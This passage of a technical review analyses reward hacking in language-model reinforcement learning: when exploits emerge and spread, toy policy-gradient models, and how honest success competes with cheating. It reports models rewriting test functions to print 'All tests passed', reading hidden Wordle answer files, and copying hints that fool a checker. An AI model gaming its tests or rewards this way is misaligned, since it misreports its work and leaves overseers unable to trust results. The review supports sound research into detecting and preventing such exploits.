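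The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is at the start of training. Self-praise may have increased late partly because it was rare. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why no exploit developed in two runs, one involving a warm tone on VerInstruct and the other a fixed format on HealthBench. Measuring each feature's starting rate alongside its odds ratio would help separate their effects.

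A larger bonus made the exploit appear earlier on HealthBench but not on VerInstruct. On HealthBench, the prevalence of the rewarded words reached 20 percent at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. On VerInstruct, the prevalence of the fixed format reached 20 percent at about step 170 with every bonus, then took about 140 more steps to reach 30 percent. The format may have been hard for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

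### Discovery within one attempt

A model can also discover an exploit partway through a long attempt and keep using it, because the discovery stays in its context, the text it can draw on while it works. Roth and colleagues tested this by having models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models could remember earlier games, and a hidden file contained each answer. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but once they had cheated, they nearly always cheated again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setting.

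The models were not being trained, though this looks like a waiting period followed by a takeoff. Their parameters stayed fixed, and each new series began without any memory of the exploit. A model that has found the file once knows where to look, so cheating again takes far less searching. This is a simpler explanation for the repetition than calling hacking "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, one success usually makes the exploit only slightly more likely, but the change carries over to new attempts.

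The two processes could reinforce each other if training rollouts are long. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an exploit in each game and, once it finds one, repeats it in every later game of the rollout. About 1 percent of ten-game rollouts would contain the exploit, ten times the rate for single games, and each of those rollouts would use it in 5.5 games on average. Long rollouts with memory could therefore make exploits appear earlier in training. Testing this would require training the models, which Roth and colleagues did not do.

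### What the prompt gives away

In their main environment, Deng and colleagues tell the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but they don't show it the function. A model that writes the missing function, perhaps only to be helpful, has already opened the loophole. They count this as a hack even if the function is merely weaker than the real tests. The real tests usually have dozens of cases, so writing a few sensible tests could count as a hack.

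Describing the exploit outright in the training prompt has a much stronger effect. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, their models used the exploit nearly 100 percent of the time.

Prime Intellect tested whether subtler instructions matter, using its writing tasks with a hidden reward for the word "silver". It trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters under three prompts, none of which mentioned silver. The table gives the step after which the word consistently appeared in more than 50 percent of responses.

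| Added instruction | 1B model | 3B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colors | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimize for any scoring patterns | 51 | not within 100 steps |

Takeoff happened earliest on both models when the prompt banned metals. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words, including "silver", more likely, and that small models handle the words "do not" less reliably. If the wait is proportional to 1/p₀, a starting rate about 56 percent higher would move the takeoff from step 64 to step 41. Counting the word under each prompt before training would test this, but it would take many samples. If "silver" started at 0.3 percent without the ban, 10,000 responses would contain it about 30 times without the ban and 47 times with it, barely enough to tell the two apart.

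A ban can also reduce cheating. When Roth and colleagues told five models to avoid hacks and play fair, all five cheated less, though they did not stop entirely. These models were much larger, and the instruction prohibited cheating in general rather than a topic close to the rewarded word. The models were also not trained during the experiment, so it does not show how such a ban affects when cheating first appears in training.

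Prime Intellect reports only one result for each model and prompt, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training setups ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent in the most variable setup. Single runs vary more than medians, and if onset times roughly follow a bell curve, two single runs with the same settings would differ by about 44 percent on average. The gap between steps 41 and 64 is also about 44 percent of their average.

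The timing of Prime Intellect's simpler exploit may vary less between runs. The 1B run without an added instruction reached 50 percent at step 64, and a run from the task difficulty experiments, apparently with the same setup, reached it at step 58. But one pair of runs is a poor guide to the usual variation. The same prompt came first on both models, but this is weak evidence that the prompts had an effect, because it would happen a third of the time even if they had none. The permission to optimize came with an earlier takeoff on the smaller model and none on the larger one, so its effect is even less clear.

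The CHERRL onsets also come from single runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a range from step 68 to step 478, but it could easily have determined the order of the three earliest onsets.

Repeating Prime Intellect's experiment ten times with each of the three prompts on the 1B model would cost about $19. The company says each of its small-model experiments costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes.

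## How honest success competes with an exploit

An exploit that is easy to find can still fail to spread after the model has tried it, because honest solutions raise the average score, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. The next table shows how much the advantage shrinks when one attempt in a group of eight uses the exploit and each of the other seven passes honestly with a given probability.

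| Honest success rate | Average advantage of a lone exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.65 |
| 20% | 1.69 |
| 50% | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.12 |

When honest attempts pass half of the time, training therefore reinforces the exploit about a third as strongly each time it appears as it would if honest attempts never passed. Training also reinforces the honest solutions, and as they become more likely, everything else, including the exploit, becomes less likely overall.

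### Three behaviors

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) includes both effects in a very small model. Geodesic is a research group that studies how a language model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns. In the toy model, the reward is 0 for failing, 0.8 for an honest attempt and 1 for an exploit. The 0.8 is the average reward for a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly, while the exploit always works.

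Each behavior i has its own parameter θ_i, and its probability is

π_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_j)

The exact policy gradient changes each parameter in proportion to the behavior's probability times its advantage:

dθ_i/dt = η π_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the behavior's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose the model starts out failing in 90 percent of rollouts, working honestly in 9 percent and exploiting in 1 percent. The average reward is then 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.082. With η = 1, one update does the following:

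| Behavior | Probability | Advantage | Change in θ | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 90% | −0.082 | −0.074 | 88.7% |
| Honest attempt | 9% | 0.718 | +0.065 | 10.2% |
| Exploit | 1% | 0.918 | +0.009 | 1.07% |

The exploit has the largest advantage, but honest attempts are nine times as common, so their parameter rises seven times as much. Continuing from this starting point gives roughly the following course:

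| Step | Failure | Honest attempt | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 9 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 18 | 9% | 89% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,900 | under 1% | 50% | 50% |

At first, the exploit and honest work both become more probable because failures are declining. The exploit's probability then falls for hundreds of steps, even though every exploit still scores above average, because honest work gains probability faster and the probabilities must sum to one.

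Once failures have nearly vanished, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work has almost no advantage left. The exploit still has an advantage of 0.2. Its share of rollouts starts to rise again when the exploit is about twice as common as failure, which happens here near step 500. If honest work were impossible and the other 99 percent of rollouts failed, the exploit would reach half of the rollouts in 54 steps instead of 1,900.

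In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that the behavior with the highest reward always ends up dominant under the exact gradient, however rare it was at the start. They also prove that if several behaviors share the highest reward, the one that starts out most common keeps pulling further ahead. In this model, an exploit that earns exactly as much as honest work but starts out rarer will never catch up. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) traces this widening gap to the fact that the size of an update depends on the behavior's probability, which also causes the seven-to-one difference above.

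Barzdukas and colleagues also tested this kind of selection on a real language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. On the training questions, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model answered as Alice almost every time. The more rewarded behavior took over from an even start, which is an easier test than a start at 1 percent.

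The toy model treats all tasks as one. An average reward of 0.8 for honest work could mean that honest attempts always pass on four-fifths of the tasks and never pass on the rest. Once the model had learned to solve the first group, the exploit would have no advantage there, but it would still have a very large advantage on the remaining tasks. A language model can tell many hard tasks from easy ones, so it might learn to cheat on the hard ones long before the exploit could compete on average. Geodesic lists training on several tasks as an extension it would like others to study, and warns that its toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

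### Luck in the first few samples

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. With the starting point above and groups of eight rollouts, only 8 percent of groups contain an exploit, while 53 percent contain an honest attempt. But when a group contains one exploit and seven failures, the exploit's parameter rises by 0.109, about 12 times the exact update.

If the learning rate is high, one such group can determine the course of a run. With η = 10, one exploit alongside seven failures would triple the exploit's odds relative to a behavior whose parameter didn't change. An honest attempt that appeared first would get a similar increase.

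Geodesic simulated training with an algorithm much like GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. When two behaviors earned the same reward and started equally common, some runs ended with one and some with the other. Outcomes varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. In the model with an exploit, training with the exact gradient led to honest work from some starting points within the simulated number of steps. But a few sampled runs from the same points found the exploit early and learned it.

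One honest run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be honest too. This kind of luck mainly affects which behavior becomes more common first. In Geodesic's model, it cannot prevent the exploit from eventually overtaking honest work, because the exploit still earns a higher reward.

### Retreat and return

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a competition like this in two models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The models worked on medium and hard programming problems and could also rewrite the function that tested their code, though the prompt never suggested it. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems.

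During roughly the first 10 steps, a large share of rollouts tried to cheat by rewriting the test function, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote new tests with specific expected results, and their own solutions did not pass them. In one example, Phi-4-mini had to check whether two strings differ by a single edit. It wrote a test asserting that "abc" and "abdc" do not, although inserting one letter turns the first into the second. The test failed, and the rollout earned only the 0.5 reward for compiling.

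From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the test function, and this time it worked. The new function printed a message such as "All tests passed" without checking anything. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in five repeated runs of each model.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9 percent of cases and Llama in 78.9 percent. Without access to the test function, they solved 1.2 and 1.9 percent of the test problems. The same models solved 15.2 and 6.8 percent when they were trained without that access from the start. Honest work was thus never close to the 0.8 in Geodesic's model, and the working exploit kept a large advantage throughout.

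Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what kind of output would pass, which made better cheating possible. The curves are also consistent with another explanation. A failed rewrite earned the same 0.5 as a failed honest attempt whose code compiled, but honest attempts sometimes earned 3.5, so training shifted probability toward them. Meanwhile, rewrites in which the test function only prints a message may have appeared occasionally and become more common. Total rewriting would then fall as the failing kind disappeared and rise again as the working kind spread. Only the working kind counts as an exploit here, and the failed rewrites could have hidden an ordinary waiting period for it. Counting print-only rewrites in each of the first 25 steps would show whether this happened.

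Wu and Tang ran two experiments to find out what brings the cheating back. In the first, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which still solved fewer problems, returned to cheating.

Second, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Each step had 256 rollouts, of which at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct ones counted. In both models, the cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. This experiment gives the clearest evidence of competition because the limit doesn't change the starting model or the problems, so the exploit's starting rate stays the same. Suppose a step contained 50 correct solutions and 5 exploits, all with equal advantages. Without a limit, the correct solutions would receive ten times as much reinforcement as the exploits, and a limit of 10 would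 reduce that to twice as much.

### Tasks that are too hard or already solved

If honest work competes with an exploit, the competition should be weakest where training has nothing to learn from honest attempts. Prime Intellect tested this in its writing tasks with a hidden reward for the word "silver". It kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how the visible score combined the rules for the text, which shifted the point where half of the texts contained the word:

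| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every rule had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the model had already mastered it, and most slowly when the model could still improve. The prompts were identical, so the word started at the same rate in every setting and the differences must have arisen during training. The experiment used only one run per setting, so the gap between 51 and 58 steps could easily be chance, but the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing. The two settings with an improvable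 score also differ by 19 steps, so something besides the room for improvement probably affects how fast the exploit spreads.

Prime Intellect explains the pattern with "competing gradients", arguing that each step provides only a little information and that a visible task with room for improvement uses up most of it. But the plain policy gradient doesn't create this competition, so it must come from another part of the training method. The reward is a weighted sum of the visible and hidden scores, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients, and a strong visible gradient doesn't reduce the hidden one.

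One possible source is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose the hidden word adds 0.2 to the reward and one text in a group of eight contains it. That text has an advantage of 2.65 if the visible scores are all equal, but an average advantage of only about 0.83 if they vary independently of the word with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Prime Intellect's software does not do this by default, but it apparently averages the loss only over rollouts with a nonzero advantage, which could have a similar effect. Suppose one rollout in a batch of 128, divided into groups of eight, contains "silver". If all the visible scores are equal, only that rollout's group has nonzero advantages, so it is one of eight rollouts in the average. It would be one of 128 if the visible scores varied in every group. The optimizer probably evens out much of this difference, and nobody has tested whether this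 averaging caused the pattern.

An exploit has the greatest advantage when the task is much too hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which every attempt failed for 156 steps and the model learned nothing. If that environment had contained a loophole, the first successful exploit would have been the only rewarded behavior in its batch.

Prime Intellect also added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v". This seemed to forbid the exploit, since any text with "silver" breaks the rule, yet the exploit spread more readily than before. The company attributes this to the rule being hard to follow in any text, which made the visible score stop rising earlier and left the hidden reward as the main thing to learn.

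The penalty for breaking the rule may also have been too small. If the rule was added to the nine in the company's example task with equal weight, breaking it removed a tenth of the visible score. Including "silver" would then still raise the total reward whenever the hidden score made up more than about 9 percent of it. A text that had already broken the rule by using "every" or "have" lost nothing more by adding "silver". A check that conflicts with an exploit can suppress it only if the penalty is larger than the reward from the exploit and honest attempts can usually pass the check.

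### Equal starting rates, different outcomes

Competition depends on how much each behavior earns and how often it appears. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that it also depends on the failures. They study a checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and rewards both equally. The wrong answers it accepts count as exploits.

Let p be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Moya and colleagues derive how the odds of an exploit among accepted answers change under the exact gradient:

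d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(L + qD)

D measures how differently the model's parameters affect exploits and correct answers, and it is never negative. The term qD describes how exploits reinforce themselves, and grows with their share. L, which the paper calls leakage, describes what happens to exploits when training favors correct answers over failures. It is positive if that change favors exploits even more than correct answers, and negative if it favors them less.

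To test the formula, Moya and colleagues built a small policy that scores answers by four numerical features. One feature separates correct answers, which average −1 on it, from exploits, which average +1. The checker accepted two-thirds of the answers at the start, and 30 percent of those were exploits. The researchers then changed only where the failures lay on the distinguishing feature:

| Average of the failures | L at the start | qD at the start | Correct answers during training |
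| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | Rose briefly, then declined |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | Rose for longer, then declined |
| +0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | Rose throughout |

All three runs began with the same share of exploits and the same rewards. In the first run, the failures were on the same side as the correct answers, so moving away from failures pushed the model toward exploits. In the last run, the failures were on the same side as the exploits, so moving away from failures also reduced the share of exploits. If onset is defined as the point where correct answers begin to decline, it came early in one run, later in another and not at all in the third.

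The result still depends on the exploits' starting share. With the failures at −0.5, correct answers rose throughout when exploits made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start. At 30 percent they rose and then declined, and at 50 percent they declined from the start. In this setup D is initially 4, so the exploits' share grows at first only if it is above 25 percent. If each kind of answer had its own parameter, as in Geodesic's model, the share would have to be above 50 percent to grow.

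These exploits were common, making up 30 percent of accepted answers and 20 percent of all answers. For a rare exploit, q is close to zero and so is qD, so L alone determines whether the exploit gains on honest work. This may help explain the retreat in *From Rebound to Remedy*. At first, many of the failures there were unsuccessful attempts to rewrite the tests, so training that discouraged them could also have discouraged successful ones. Once most failures were honest programs with bugs, the same process might have favored cheating. Measuring L in a language model during such a run would test this idea.

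Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent failed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

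The fine-tuning examples contained equal shares of correct answers and copying, the exploit, and both earned equal rewards. Yet on average over five runs, copying almost entirely replaced correct answers, plausibly because copying is one simple operation that works on every prompt, while a correct answer requires several replacements that can each go wrong. The fine-tuned model may also have produced fewer correct answers than its examples contained, which would have made copying more common from the start of reinforcement learning.

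### What difficulty changes

Harder tasks reduce honest success, but they can also change how often a model tries to cheat at the start of training, so either effect could explain a change in when exploits appear. Prime Intellect's scoring experiment and the limit on correct rollouts in *From Rebound to Remedy* avoid this ambiguity because they changed when exploits appeared without changing the starting rate of cheating.

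Experiments that replace the tasks themselves separate the two effects less cleanly, but one of them has many more runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports training Qwen3-4B ten times on each of three equally large sets of programming problems, where the model could cheat by redefining the test function. Before training, the model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the problems in the three sets. On the hardest set, all ten runs learned the exploit within 400 steps. On the easiest set, six did, and the exploit appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so easier problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit.

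With ten runs per set, the difference between ten and six could still be chance, since a gap at least this large would arise about 9 percent of the time if the sets made no difference. The statistical evidence for the delay is much stronger. Part of the delay arises because the researchers define onset as the point where exploits outnumber correct solutions, so a model that solves more problems must also exploit more often to reach it. But once an exploit starts to spread, it usually passes such thresholds quickly, so the definition probably explains only a small part of the 70 steps.

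This result seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's finding that tasks the model has already mastered let an exploit spread sooner, but the two exploits earn reward differently. The word "silver" adds its reward to whatever the text has already earned, so it has an advantage even in a perfect text. Rewriting the tests earns the same reward as a correct program, so it gains nothing on a problem that the model always solves. Easy tasks can therefore hold back an exploit that replaces honest work, but not one that the model can add to it.

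Difficulty probably has less influence on when an exploit first appears. With the same model and loophole in *Steering RL Training*, the average wait for a first attempt was only about four steps. The starting rate of attempts on the easier problems would have to be about 17 times lower for this wait by itself to add 70 steps. A smaller drop could still have contributed to the delay by slowing the exploit's growth after the first attempt.

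Harder tasks do raise an exploit's starting rate in some other settings. Roth and colleagues gave five language models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution or using a bug in the game's code. Without any training, most of them cheated more often as the puzzles got harder. Under the 1/p₀ law, if harder training tasks doubled an exploit's starting rate, they would halve the whole delay. Weaker competition from honest solutions would shorten it further.

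## Exploits the starting model would almost never produce

In the delay formulas, when an exploit takes off depends mainly on its starting rate. One objection is that the policy changes throughout training, so after thousands of updates a model may cheat in ways that the starting model would not have tried in any feasible number of rollouts.

An exploit that the starting model would almost never produce still has to appear in a rollout before training can directly reinforce it. But that rollout comes from a later version of the model, which may produce the exploit thousands of times as often as the starting model did. If so, earlier training must have raised the rate before the exploit first appeared, perhaps by rewarding partial versions of it, making the model more capable, or teaching the model a related habit on other tasks.

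### Partial exploits that earn reward

A cheat might require three unlikely choices in sequence, where the model edits a test, then changes the program that runs the tests, and then changes the record used to calculate the score. If the starting model makes the first choice in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and makes each later choice in 1 of 1,000 rollouts where it made the previous one, it completes the cheat in one of a billion rollouts. If that rate never changed, a run as long as DeepSeek-AI's, with about 5.3 million rollouts, would have about a 0.5% chance of containing the cheat at least once.

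Now suppose that each choice earns an additional point. Once training has made the first choice a habit, two choices are as likely as one choice used to be:

| Stage of training | At least one choice | At least two choices | All three choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| First choice learned | Nearly always | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Second choice learned | Nearly always | Nearly always | 1 in 1,000 |

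If each choice takes about 100 steps to spread, as an exploit with a similar starting rate did in *Steering RL Training*, the full cheat becomes dominant after roughly 300 steps. If only the full cheat earned a reward, it would first appear after 977,000 steps on average, even with 1,024 rollouts per step. The plain policy gradient would then need tens of millions of steps to spread it at the same learning rate.

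This only works if each further choice gets more reward than the one before. If editing one test already gave full reward, a rollout that also changed the test program would score the same as the rest of its group and have an advantage of zero. Training would then not favor anything beyond the easiest exploit. It could still lead to a harder exploit if later tasks blocked the easy one and left the harder one open. A developer who closes loopholes one at a time during a run might create such a sequence by accident, although the blocked exploit would also become less common once it stopped getting rewards.

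Responses can also grow longer through many small steps. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to two pretrained models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Early on, the algorithm gave every token equal weight, so long responses counted for more in each update. Responses kept getting longer, even to easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. A model that usually writes a page will hardly ever write 20 pages, but it will sometimes write slightly more than a page, and reinforcing those longer responses makes two pages more likely.

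In one experiment with the smaller model, a loose formatting rule let responses continue after the answer, and the model learned to append endless garbled text. The average reward stayed flat, so this was probably more a side effect of how the algorithm weighted long responses than an exploit that raised the reward. The problem went away when responses were required to stop after the answer.

### When a model becomes able to cheat

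A model may know about an exploit and try it regularly, but lack the skill to make it work. Suppose it tries the exploit in 1 of every 100 rollouts, and all 20 of the exploit's operations must succeed. The next table shows how the rate of working exploits depends on the model's skill at each operation.

| Success rate per operation | Working exploits |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 100 million rollouts |
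| 70% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 800 |

Ordinary programming practice could produce this improvement even if no rollout contained a working exploit. But honest solutions would also improve, which would shrink the exploit's advantage.

The table also shows how a gradual improvement in skill can make an exploit appear suddenly. With 512 rollouts per step and a skill of 50 percent, a working exploit would take about 200,000 steps on average to appear. At a skill of 90 percent, it would take less than two.

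*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared reinforcement learning agents of different capacity, training them on nine flawed rewards across four environments and evaluating them on the true rewards. Some of the flawed rewards gave the wrong weight to a real goal, such as short commutes compared with gentle acceleration. Others measured the goal by the wrong quantity or over too small a domain. In five of the nine cases the true reward dropped, and in four the agents' behavior changed abruptly as their capacity increased.

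The study compared separate agents, so it does not show one agent crossing such a threshold during training. Newer evidence about language models also comes mostly from comparing successive generations. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) reports that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable, and that some have caused real incidents. Newer models also train in different environments, so their greater ability is probably only part of the reason.

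### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities, a list of exploits that the starting model can carry out may miss important ones. Researchers disagree about how often training adds new abilities. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but have little effect on pass@k when k is large.

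*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In the paper's own training runs, the success rate with one attempt at each training problem rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

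The starting models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could, plus some that the trained models could not. Yue and colleagues read some of the rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses, and found that most of the problems they checked had at least one answer with sound reasoning. Raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's did not recover the lost solutions. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its pass@k at every k measured.

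If exploits behave like these solutions, most of the cheating seen during training should already appear in about a thousand attempts by the starting model. But a single exploit can work on every task, so the model gets many more chances to find it than to find the solution to any one mathematics problem. Each training step in these experiments used 128 of 2,000 problems, with eight responses to each. In 100 steps, the model would therefore get about 50 tries at any one problem, but 102,400 tries at an exploit that works on all of them. If the model produced each at a rate of 1 in 10,000 tries, it would almost certainly never find the solution, but would find the exploit about ten times. Training could therefore spread exploits that are much rarer than the rarest solutions the model can learn.

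#### Longer training and closer checks

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training with a method called ProRL does expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning. Each model and its starting model attempted every problem eight times.

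Yang separated each improvement into three parts. Finishing is how often a model gives an answer before it reaches the length limit. Reliability is how often its finished answers are right. Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got them all wrong. Most of the improvement came from finishing and reliability, and reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

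Even this small figure is too high, because a solution that the starting model produces 5 percent of the time will be missing from eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Yang checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when the models answered again, and in 9 the answers differed only in form. Only 3 were real differences in physics.

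ProRL v2 did show some sign of new abilities. On three problems that its starting model always failed, it succeeded in at least half of its attempts, and there were no problems where the reverse was true. Across the released models, however, the number of training steps had little relation to such gains. Longer training gives a rare exploit more chances to appear and leaves time for a sequence of partial exploits, but these results suggest that longer training alone seldom takes a model far beyond what it could already do.

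Reinforcement learning can also make an exploit dependable without adding any knowledge if the model often starts the exploit but runs out of space, or carries it out correctly only occasionally.

#### Evidence for expansion

Several results from 2026 suggest that the outcome depends on the starting model, the task and the algorithm. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared training the same pretrained model on grade-school mathematics problems with and without supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in both cases, but pass@32 rose without the fine-tuning and fell with it. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar decline in a single run with a 14-billion-parameter model, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

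*Ring-Zero* also started from pretrained models and used a much larger k. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as discovery followed by sharpening. Part of the early rise could come from better formatting, since pretrained models often answer in an unusable format until training corrects it. If exploits follow the same pattern, a run that begins directly after pretraining would add most of its new exploits early. The paper also argues that reinforcement learning cannot supply concepts missing from pretraining. But the environment can supply some of them, for example when a model reads the test program's source code during a task.

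Agents that take many actions per task might learn more, because they see the results of their actions and can combine familiar steps in new ways. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with the better of two attempts than the original model did with the best of 16, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, because a solution the original model finds in 2 percent of attempts would be missing from all 16 about 72 percent of the time. For exploits, the distinction may not matter much, because a cheat that spreads to most rollouts causes the same trouble whether it was new or merely rare at the start.

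The algorithm may also matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that, unlike GRPO, raised pass@k above the starting model's level in most tests, even for very large k. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 1,000 steps with each method and examined the solutions that only the model trained with the new method had found. Both the starting model and the GRPO model gave these solutions a low probability. An algorithm that learns better from rare successes should also learn better from rare exploits.

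*Select and Improve* (2026) helps reconcile these findings by separating two processes. In its experiments, the model learned within about 40 steps which of its existing strategies to use on which problems. The strategies themselves improved more slowly, and only when the training problems were hard enough. An exploit that works on the first try would need only the faster process of selection. An exploit that takes skill could spread early in a crude form and improve later if the environment rewards better versions.

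*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, but suggests that training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behavior near the limit of its ability. Training therefore seems more likely to produce unexpected exploits just beyond the starting model's ability than exploits that require entirely new knowledge. The evidence does not rule out exploits that require new knowledge, especially in long runs with many different tasks, which most of these experiments did not include.

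### Habits learned on other tasks

Learning to cheat on one task can also make a model more likely to cheat on another. Suppose an exploit on the first task grows from 0.1 to 99 percent of rollouts, which raises its log odds by 11.5. If 60 percent of that change carries over to a second task, the probability of an exploit there rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand before it has ever appeared. If only 20 percent carries over, the probability rises tenfold, to one in 100,000.

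Such transfer does occur. Khalifa and colleagues' model, for example, learned to cheat on number puzzles and then also cheated on programming problems. But some models transfer such habits much more readily than others.

It is hard to predict which habits will carry over. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) reports a contest to forecast how fine-tuning a model to have more or less of one trait would change its other traits. The contest covered 24 traits, and forecasts were scored on how well they ranked the changes, where 0 meant no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. The best entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its blank predictions were counted as forecasts of no change. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so transfer in reinforcement learning may be easier or harder to forecast.

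#### Why varied tasks could favor reward-seeking

Reasoning about how to obtain reward might be useful in almost every environment. Alexander Meinke of the safety lab Apollo Research studies this habit in *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from 2026. He loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons this way across many environments and acts on that reasoning. A reward-seeker does not have to cheat, because an honest solution may score best, but a model that thinks about how its work will be graded is more likely to notice a loophole. Training need not produce a reward-seeker, because a model can also earn high rewards without thinking about them.

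In each environment, let p be the share of rollouts with reward-seeking reasoning, s the average reward of those rollouts, and l the average reward of the others. The overall average reward is

R = ps + (1 − p)l

Under the plain policy gradient, the log odds θ of reward-seeking then change at the speed

dθ/dt = η p(1 − p)(s − l)

This is the equation for a single exploit, with the gap s − l in place of a reward of 1. Unlike that reward, the gap shrinks during training. While reward-seeking is rare, the model mostly practices solving the task in other ways, so l rises. If l reaches s before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

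Meinke then lets the model train in many environments at once. Reward-seeking learned in one environment can carry over to the others, while ordinary skills may be specific to each. In the extreme case, reward-seeking carries over completely and ordinary skills not at all, so with N environments, θ rises N times as fast but each ordinary skill improves no faster than before.

The number of environments that reward-seeking needs to win follows from the growth equation. Let G be the gap s − l added up over the time until ordinary attempts catch up. While p is small, its growth is close to ηN(s − l)p², so it takes off in time only if N is larger than about

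1/(ηGp₀)

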